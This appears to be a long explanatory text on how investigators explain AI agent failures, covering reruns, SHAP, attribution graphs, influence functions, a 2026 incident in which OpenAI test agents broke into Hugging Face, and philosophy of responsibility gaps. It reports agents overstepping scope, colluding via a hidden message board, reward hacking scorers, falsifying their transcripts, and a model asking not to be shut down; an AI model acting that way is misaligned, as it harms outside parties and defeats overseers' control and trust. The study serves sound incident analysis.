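A rerun can test a cause that a transcript only suggests. The Uber investigation included two simulated reruns. Volvo tested its own emergency braking, which had been off because Uber's software was driving. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of her walk and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber tested its revised software, which labelled her a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. However, each company was testing its own product, and Volvo assumed ideal sensors. Uber had changed several things at once, so its simulation doesn't show which change would have been enough.

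With a language-model agent, one rerun proves little because the agent may act differently by chance. Suppose the traveller asks why the booking agent paid for Porto without checking with anyone. An investigator suspects a line in the travel company's instructions: "Fares change quickly, so avoid delays." The investigator runs the agent 100 times with the line and 100 times without it. The agent pays without asking in 40 of the runs with the line and 5 of the runs without it. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is standard:

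difference = 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35
standard error = √(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.054
95% interval = 0.35 ± 1.96 × 0.054 ≈ 0.24 to 0.46

The line therefore raises the chance of an unapproved payment by about 35 percentage points, and the data are consistent with anything from about 24 to 46.

But the traveller wants to know about one booking, not an average. Would the agent have asked first on that occasion if the line had been missing? Imagine 100 occasions on which the agent has the line and pays without asking on 40. Without the line, it would do so on 5 of the same 100. If all 5 are among the 40, the line made the difference on the other 35, which is 35/40, or 87.5 per cent. If some of the 5 are occasions on which the line would have prevented the payment, the share is higher. So the chance that the line was necessary, given that the agent paid without asking, is at least

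(0.40 − 0.05)/0.40 = 87.5%

Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved this bound in 2000. The bound equals the exact probability only if the line never prevents a payment that would otherwise have happened. It is also subject to sampling error in the two rates. With 100 runs for each rate, its 95 per cent interval is roughly 70 to 95 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the reruns use the same model, settings and tools as the original, and that they are independent of one another. It also assumes that the original booking was typical of the group with the line, and that the investigator changed nothing except the line. This last condition is hard to meet. If the reruns start just before the payment, the agent's earlier reasoning may already mention the need to avoid delays, and deleting the line won't remove that. If they start from the beginning, many may never reach Porto.

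A rerun can also miss a real cause. If another instruction says "complete bookings in one session", either instruction might be enough to stop the agent asking, so removing just one would change nothing. If the investigator tests 20 irrelevant factors, one will probably appear to matter by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Rare acts take many runs to study, because an act that occurs once in 10,000 runs will appear only about three times in 30,000.

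Switching off the random draw doesn't always make a run repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt to a model 1,000 times with the draw switched off and got 80 different answers. The computer processed the prompt in groups with other requests, and the size of the group changed the order of the arithmetic. This caused tiny rounding differences, which could change which word fragment scored highest. The team removed the variation by rewriting parts of the software, but a deployer that uses another company's model usually can't do this.

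The outside world is often harder to restore than the model. The investigator can feed the stored fares back to the booking agent, but if the agent searches for a flight to Seville in a rerun, no stored result exists. Someone must invent one or let the agent search today's fares. In the experiment with Ash and Flux, the agents also responded to people, who could not repeat exactly what they had said and done. Benchmark designers can plan for reruns, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) provides an environment for rerunning its failed tasks, but few real incidents happen in such an environment.

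Explaining simpler agents doesn't require repeated runs. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) describes a program that schedules hospital nurses by minimising penalties for broken rules. Ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3 points. Putting one nurse on a shift that needs three adds 5 points plus 1 for each of the two missing nurses, or 7 in total. If someone asks why a nurse works days, the program can calculate the penalty for the alternative. As with Winikoff's coffee-seeking agent, the answer comes from the rules the program uses, so no statistics are needed.

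### Scores for the inputs

Removing one factor at a time works poorly when factors interact, so researchers have developed methods that divide the credit among all of them. The best known is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Using a rule from game theory, it adds the factors in every possible order and averages the change each one makes.

Suppose a typical applicant has a credit score of 650. A low income alone lowers it by 30 points, a missed payment alone lowers it by 40, and the two together lower it by 110. Income takes off 30 points if it is added first and 70 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, −50. The missed payment's is −60. A method that removed each factor from the full application would give −70 for income and −80 for the missed payment. Both calculations are correct, but the second measures only the effect of each factor when the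 other is present.

The choice of method therefore affects the explanation, and a company could choose whichever method made its decision look best. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Most of the 25 data scientists they interviewed had met such disagreements in their own work and had no principled way of resolving them.

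SHAP works better for a credit-scoring model with a dozen inputs than for an agent with a long transcript. Even 20 inputs have about a million combinations, so the software has to estimate the SHAP values from a sample of them. The values also describe how the output responds to the inputs but don't show the calculation that connects them.

### Measuring what happens inside

To follow that calculation, researchers need units they can interpret, but a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced part of the model with a trained substitute that does similar work using "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, such as texts about Texas. They then run a prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature contributes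 to the others and to the output, and remove the minor connections. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how the features produced a particular output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, also examined how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than the graph alone, because it shows that the model used those features to reach its answer.

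The team also investigated how Haiku comes to invent facts. By default, some features push Haiku towards declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Haiku could name Michael Jordan's sport but declined to answer for an unknown name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it answered that Batkin played chess. This suggests that a model might invent a court case when a name is familiar enough to switch off the refusal but the model has no useful information about it. The experiment doesn't show that this happened in any particular incident involving a lawyer.

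These methods leave most of a model's behaviour unexplained. The researchers say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are mostly successes. In their tests, the replacement model chose the same next word fragment as the original only about half the time. A graph corrects for this by adding error terms, which make the output match but have no interpretation. It also doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to attend to, though this may be the most important part of the explanation. Anthropic estimated that people needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, and an agent's transcript can contain tens of thousands of words.

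Researchers can test a specific hypothesis about an agent's behaviour without mapping all of the model's computation. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found internal patterns connected with recognising a test and suppressed them. In some cases the model then behaved worse, which suggests that its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. An investigator could use a similar method to test whether an agent carried out an attack partly because it believed the exercise was simulated.

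Another approach translates internal activity into sentences. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained a language model to take in another model's activity and answer questions about it. It could sometimes recover information that the other model had learned in training but that appeared nowhere in the text. This might help investigators find causes they had not thought of. But its answers are a language model's output and may be fluent guesses, so investigators still need to change the activity and see whether the decision changes.

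All of this requires access to the numbers inside the model. The travel company that rents its model from a developer usually has only the text going in and out, so it can rerun the booking but can't examine those numbers.

### Tracing a habit to training data

Attribution graphs may show how a feature affected a decision without showing how training produced the feature. Researchers can test this directly by removing some training data, retraining the model and comparing the results. For a large model, each comparison could take as much computation as the original training, so researchers use influence functions to estimate the effect of removing the data. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied this technique from statistics to modern machine learning in 2017.

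Consider a "model" that consists of one number, the average of four fares: £60, £70, £80 and £190. The average is £100. Without the £190 fare, it would be £70, a drop of £30. An influence function estimates the drop without recalculating the average. It divides the fare's distance from the average by the number of fares, 90/4, and gets £22.50. The estimate is poor for four fares, but for 1,000 it would be off by only about 0.1 per cent. For a language model, the estimated effect of removing a training text z is

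Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where θ stands for all the model's numbers, n is the number of training texts, and ∇L(z) describes how each number affects the error on z. The table H describes how the numbers affect the total error in pairs. A second calculation then shows how much the change Δθ would alter the probability of the decision.

A model with 52 billion parameters would need a table with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic used a compressed approximation of the table in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They still had to calculate the gradient of the loss, ∇L(z), for every text z they considered. Doing this for the whole training set would have taken about as much computation as training the model, so they searched only part of the set.

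One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant asked not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were otherwise irrelevant. For a model with 52 billion parameters, they involved survival instincts and humanlike emotions in AI. The larger model's reply therefore seems to have drawn on themes rather than phrases, which roughly explains it in terms of training history. Influence was spread over many texts, so the researchers could not attribute the reply to a single source.

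Such estimates are least reliable for large neural networks, where they would be most useful. They assume that removing a text would change the model only slightly and that training had settled into a stable solution. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found that estimates for deeper networks often did not match the results of retraining.

Training by reward adds another difficulty. The booking agent may have learned to try other airports from its own attempts at training tasks and the scores they received, rather than from text on the internet. The developer can trace the habit to those attempts only if it kept records of them. Otherwise it must repeat the training with some tasks removed, perhaps on a smaller model that may not develop the same habits.

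Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments linked attacks on outside systems to the group, not to any single environment. Leaving out one environment at a time would take another 80 training runs. If two environments could each teach the behaviour alone, the model would still learn it when either one was removed, so both would look harmless.

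## What did investigators establish about the 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested went beyond their permitted scope and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, but they could not rerun most of the agents' decisions because OpenAI had cut off access to the model that made them.

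### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The company could tell that an automated agent was responsible, but its notice, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, described the language model behind the agent as "still not known". On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research network, which staff linked to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. At first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved to an account outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the same account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

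According to OpenAI's August technical report, the activity that set off the alert had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the company discovered the intrusion while investigating something else, a week after it had ended. There had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff investigating another alert found agents using such a board during an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or what it meant.

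So the intrusion was unforeseen, but some OpenAI staff had already seen this kind of behaviour. OpenAI says it is still reviewing why they did not raise the alarm sooner.

### The first account of the motive

OpenAI (2026) gave its first explanation on 21 July. It said the models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the test's solutions from its database. OpenAI called these findings preliminary, but also wrote that "all evidence" pointed to this narrow goal. Fortune (2026) reported both statements the same day.

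This explains the act in terms of a goal (passing the test) and a belief (that Hugging Face held the answers). This reading is natural, and Hugging Face seems to have started from a similar one. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on 30 July Hugging Face replaced its stronger wording about an answer key with a statement about apparent connections.

### Three investigators and six days

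OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

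On the first visit, the investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then received about 200 more. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know what was missing. On the second visit, they took a random sample of messages, picked out the 15 that concerned the attack and searched for the agents that wrote them, but found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

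OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and another six to a probable author. They learned only on this third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

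OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and whether ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how OpenAI handled the incident.

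OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the others. It also cut some background on how the main model was trained. The investigators state that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### What the agents were after

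In each ExploitGym task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

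Within hours of the first message on the board, agents using it had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they obtained the flag. So they began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and hoped that records at Hugging Face would show how it worked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Explaining why they attacked another company therefore requires mentioning this false belief as well as their goal.

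METR concludes that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. "Motive" here means the goal an agent gave for an act in its written reasoning. To compare motives, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
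|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents had both of the first two motives, since 97 + 89 − 100 = 86. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not check these labels in detail. They also think the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might read the record of another run to learn about scoring. These 100 agents joined a few hours after the first breakthrough, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started the attack.

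The agents' situation supports METR's conclusion better than the labels, which would be weak evidence on their own. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no proper solution, so an answer key would have added little.

One of the attack's main coordinators, an agent called JAN183411, fits neither description neatly. In its reasoning, it mentioned looking for the logs of earlier agents that had attempted its task. It added that even if all of them had failed, the logs might contain "novel exploration", and that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". This sounds partly like a search for a solution and partly like a hope of finding something useful. METR found that agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them.

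OpenAI published its own findings on 26 August, the same day as METR, and kept closer to its first account. Its technical report says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls such cheating "a primary driver" of the incident. But the post also says that most agents already had the correct flag, continued because they misunderstood the scorer, and did not improve their scores by doing so. The two organisations therefore agree on most of the facts and differ in emphasis. They may also be describing different stages, because OpenAI's example of an agent searching for solutions dates from 9 July and METR's 100 agents joined on 11 July.

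The agents' reason for the attack affects what a developer should do next. Keeping the answers out of reach makes sense if the agents wanted them, but would have achieved little if they were trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. In that case, telling them how the scorer worked might have removed their reason for the attack, but they would then probably have submitted the flags they had not earned, and OpenAI would have recorded false successes.

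### OpenAI's causal account

The agents' motive, even if correctly identified, does not explain why so many were willing to enter another company's systems. Their instructions limited them to the intended flaw. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical. OpenAI attributes their behaviour to a combination of unsolvable tasks, persistence and training that had rewarded related behaviour, and says that agents also adopted one another's goals on the board.

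OpenAI designed the agents to be persistent, though nobody there intended them to do what they did. It had trained the internal model to keep working and to collaborate with other agents, and it gave some agents enough budget to run for days. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to find the board and take part.

OpenAI used automated monitors to search the reasoning from old training runs. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Its reasoning had included a question about whether this was allowed, followed by "We just need solve. Fine." Another agent had to publish a post with a specific timestamp, but its tools had no way to set one. It went beyond the access it had been given and was also rewarded.

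OpenAI found that this sort of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but its more serious forms rose sharply. OpenAI believes this habit came from legitimate training, in which agents learned to cooperate through an official tool.

The rise in probing is consistent with the rewards strengthening this kind of reward hacking. But a model usually becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model might find more openings even if the rewards had not favoured them. Separating these causes would take a before-and-after comparison like Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to what the model did in July.

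Experiments provide better evidence about the role of the circumstances. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall to less than a hundredth of its original level when the models ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's commercial products. The setting clearly mattered, but OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result does not show how much each contributed. The result also does not rule out the model as a cause, because the sparser instructions in the original test had not told the agents to attack anyone.

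### The unsolved tasks

The most striking number in OpenAI's account concerns the tasks themselves. Before the incident, none of its models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Let D be the number of tasks discussed. Then

share of the unsolved tasks discussed = 0.93D/198
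share of the other tasks discussed = 0.07D/700

Dividing the first by the second removes D:

(0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the board. The 93 per cent is rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

The 198 unsolved tasks are not necessarily the same as the impossible ones. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. If the same share applied to the tasks, 270 to 360 of them would be impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's scorer may explain why this is well over 198. It accepted a correct flag however the agent got it, so earlier models could have passed some of these tasks by another route.

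The ratio also mixes two effects. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for a way round it. It also keeps the agent running after others have finished, which gives it more time to come across the board. Both effects come from the task, so OpenAI has good grounds for blaming the unsolved tasks for the overall pattern. Removing those tasks would probably have prevented most of the traffic on the board.

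But this doesn't explain why any particular agent joined in. Most agents with unsolved tasks apparently did not. Suppose OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about the fewest that "tens of thousands" can mean, and spread them evenly over the tasks. About 4,400 would have had unsolved tasks. Even if all 1,200 agents on the board came from this group, nearly three-quarters of it would never have used the board. Some of them had less time or ran on a less persistent model, but that still means an unsolved task was not enough by itself to make an agent join in.

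The ratio of 47 does not establish how likely it is that the cause was necessary for each agent. Tian and Pearl proved a bound for that probability, which here would be (47 − 1)/47, or 98 per cent. But the ratio compares tasks, and several agents could have the same task. The agents were also recruiting each other, so their runs were not independent. Even a valid result would explain only how an agent came to be on the board, not why it attacked Hugging Face once it was there.

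The unsolved tasks explain even less at that second stage. METR counted 533 agents that were active on the board during the attack and had been there for at least four hours before it began. More than 90 per cent of them joined in. If nearly all the agents on the board had unsolved tasks, the tasks can't explain why some joined and others stayed out.

The agents reasoned differently in similar circumstances. One noticed that another agent seemed to be uploading harmful data to Hugging Face, described this as malicious and decided to stay away. A second acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited the impossible task as a justification, but that does not explain why the first agent refused. A third agent paused because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, and another agent then posted "GO" and gave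 it six minutes.

Replays with and without that message could show whether it made a difference, but they would need the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR's team could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it prevents the most informative experiment while it lasts. Researchers could run a replay with GPT-5.6 Sol, but that would show how a different model responds.

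### Unreliable records and an analyst that took part

The investigators believe their transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. Some transcripts end early, and others lost sections when an agent's virtual computer was reset. A small amount of communication took place elsewhere. The transcripts did not record the time of each action, so the team estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to look up the date.

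A more unusual problem is that agents altered entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. All the cases investigators found were small, obvious trials, apparently intended to fool the automated scorer rather than people. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but good falsification would be hard to detect. The board offered a partial check, as Volvo's recorders did in the Uber case, because a message on it should match an action in some agent's transcript.

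Many of the transcripts run to millions of word fragments each, so three people could not have read the material in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The three people checked what they could and found serious errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

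The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first analysis agent might have been too severe, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

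GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so it was an awkward choice of analyst. The investigators noticed no lies, but they say they can't rule out that it lied or slanted its analysis. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have been a useful check, but OpenAI might not have wanted to share raw transcripts with a competitor.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes mostly from simple text searches and depends little on the model's judgement. The table of motives depends almost entirely on that judgement, and also on whether the agents' written reasoning gave their real reasons. The investigators searched for signs that agents had manipulated their reasoning to fool the scorer and found none. This is somewhat reassuring, but a rationale could still have looked honest and left something out.

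### Was the inquiry independent?

METR describes the investigation as independent, but critics could object to several of its terms. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could cut text. It also added the question of whether ExploitGym had contributed, which shifts some attention from the model to the test. The investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their drafts in response to OpenAI's comments. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

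The investigators concede part of this objection. They write that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this concern affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims. They credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and providing further data on request.

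The published findings give this reply some support. The report departs from OpenAI's first account of the motive and describes agents tampering with their own records. It identifies only three to six agents that even considered alerting a human, none of which did. A company with complete control over the text would be unlikely to include all this. OpenAI also invited the team back twice to fix gaps the team had pointed out, when it could have published the weaker version.

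Concerns about the investigation's limited scope are harder to answer. The investigators had agreed not to investigate the training, and a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important applies only to what they wrote. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The outside evidence is fairly strong on what the agents did and wrote, but the public has only OpenAI's account of how training produced agents willing to do it and why staff let the tests continue after the warning on 27 June. Proposals for standing investigators would have to address this gap.

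## Is anyone responsible for what the makers could not foresee?

OpenAI trained its agents to be persistent, gave many of them tasks that no model had solved, and resumed the tests after a warning. But nobody at OpenAI intended or expected an attack on Hugging Face. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone can deserve blame for what a machine does in such cases.

### The two conditions of blame

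*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) traces the usual conditions of blame to Aristotle. People deserve blame for an act only if they had enough control over it and knew what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient poison from a bottle that somebody else mislabelled lacks knowledge. Lacking either one normally excuses a person, unless the lack is their own fault, as when the driver had skipped the brake inspection.

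Aristotle also counts not knowing one's instrument as a kind of ignorance. Coeckelbergh applies this to a judge who, in a sense, doesn't know what she is doing because she relies on an AI system's estimate that a defendant will reoffend without knowing how the system reached it.

Suppose the booking agent gets a date wrong and a traveller misses her brother's wedding. The developer's engineers neither picked the date nor knew the agent would pick it, so they seem to have both excuses.

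### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, turned cases like this into a general argument. With an ordinary machine, he writes, the operating manual settles who is responsible. It tells the operator what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes over control. If a candle burns down the house, the person who lit it is to blame. If the candle explodes, the maker is, because nobody who lights a candle expects an explosion. Machines that learn break this arrangement, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

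1. It is just to blame someone for an outcome only if they had enough control and knowledge.
2. A machine that learns while in use acts on rules that its makers did not write and can't predict.
3. So its makers lack enough control and knowledge of its particular acts.
4. Its operators lack them too, because no manual can tell them what the machine will do.
5. So for some of its acts, it is not just to blame anyone.

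One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own settings since installation. A mathematical proof that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum doesn't help, because the system learns by trial and error and will make mistakes on the way. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to deal with the responsibility gap.

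Unlike this lift, the model in an AI agent usually stays fixed after training. This weakens the second premise less than one might expect, because random draws, live fares and untested situations make a fixed model hard to predict too, and agents with lasting memory, such as Ash, can still change how they behave. The third step is more vulnerable. It assumes that someone who can't predict a particular act has too little control and knowledge to deserve blame for it, and most of Matthias's critics deny this in one way or another.

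### Sparrow's bomber

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft made the decision.

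Sparrow rules out the programmers because they may have warned the buyers of the danger, and because the more autonomous a system is, the less they determine its choices. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. He allows that commanders may be responsible for what existing weapons do, just as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land off target. But once a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks, the officer would be blamed for decisions she did not control. He also rules out the machine, because only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but not mature enough to bear responsibility themselves.

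Sparrow also relies on a premise that Matthias lacks, that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He holds that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what their reasons were. He therefore concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

Not all of Sparrow's comparisons support his argument. Parents escape blame for what their grown children do largely because the children are responsible, and Sparrow denies that the machine is. Most people also blame a commander who sends children into battle more than one who sends adults. Sparrow could answer that they blame the commander for recruiting children, not for a particular killing that the commander neither ordered nor expected. When a company releases an AI system, the same distinction arises between blame for releasing it and blame for a particular decision the company did not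 foresee.

### The decision to release

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders do have control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. An officer who can't choose whom the weapon will attack can still choose whether to send it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the manager of a car company can deserve blame for a crash if the manager put the vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about blaming the engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

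Matthias anticipates this reply in a note. He grants that a manufacturer might deserve blame for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but calls this "a different point" from blame for what a lift does on a given day. Whether it is different depends on a much older dispute about whether luck affects blame. If two companies release equally untested agents and only one agent causes harm, some philosophers would blame both companies equally, because both made the same reckless decision. If they are right, the companies are to blame only for the release, and the harm adds no further blame to assign. Others would blame the unlucky company more, just as they blame a drunk driver for killing a pedestrian he never saw. If they are right, the people who took the risk are also to blame for the harm. On either view, someone is to blame for a careless release.

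The critics face a harder case when the developer has been careful. Suppose the developer tested the booking agent thoroughly, warned its users and limited its access, and the agent does far more good than harm, but the traveller still misses the wedding. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose 2016 paper Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that nobody may be to blame then. They compare the case to a bridge that collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), asks defenders of the gap to say more clearly when it arises and why it would matter. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap.

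These critics are right that if nobody did anything wrong, the lack of a culprit may just be the correct verdict. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what precautions are reasonable for a bridge, whereas for AI this is still in dispute. Simpson and Müller want the tolerated rate of failure to be as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this would leave the judgement to technical experts, who may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. That is a reason not to accept a developer's word that it was careful. But although an unsettled standard makes it hard to tell whether anyone deserves blame, it doesn't show that nobody does.

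### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Another reply is that people can be blamed for harm if they could foresee the kind of harm, even if they could not foresee the particular case. Someone who throws bricks off a roof can be blamed without knowing whom they will hit. Matthias rejects this kind of foresight as a basis for responsibility. He says the fact that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance is no guarantee against errors and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

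But people deserve blame for many things they could not be sure of avoiding. His own figure means that the manufacturer should expect about 300 of a city's 10,000 lifts to fall short. If a lift that falls short could trap someone, the manufacturer has a reason to fit alarms, and not knowing which lift would fail would be an odd excuse for leaving them out.

Foreseeing a general kind of harm counts toward responsibility only if that kind is narrow enough to suggest a precaution. Before its model submitted the false murder tip in Philadelphia, Anthropic had told it not to make "destructive" submissions, so someone had apparently considered the harm a form could do on a live website. It is fair to ask why the test used live pages, even though nobody expected a murder tip. The Hugging Face case is less clear. OpenAI staff had seen agents using an improvised message board and gaining unauthorised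 internet access, but a mass attack on another company goes some way beyond either. Calling all of it "unauthorised activity" makes the attack look more foreseeable than it was.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every act in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the robots do. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about fairness, since a general who volunteers has little reason to complain about being held responsible.

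But her signature doesn't make her guilty of wrongdoing. If one of 10,000 robots kills a prisoner, she may owe the family an apology, her resignation and her help with the inquiry, but it would be a mistake to resent her as if she were a murderer. The family also still wouldn't know why the prisoner died, even though they would know whom to ask.

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) argues that computing professionals have a duty to take responsibility for the systems they design even when they are not to blame for the harm. Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own makes this plausible, because the driver would seem callous if he felt no more than a bystander does. For medical systems whose workings doctors can't see, *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes that the people involved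 take on responsibility together. Such proposals leave Matthias's conclusion about blame largely intact and offer victims something other than blame.

### When the company knows more than its staff

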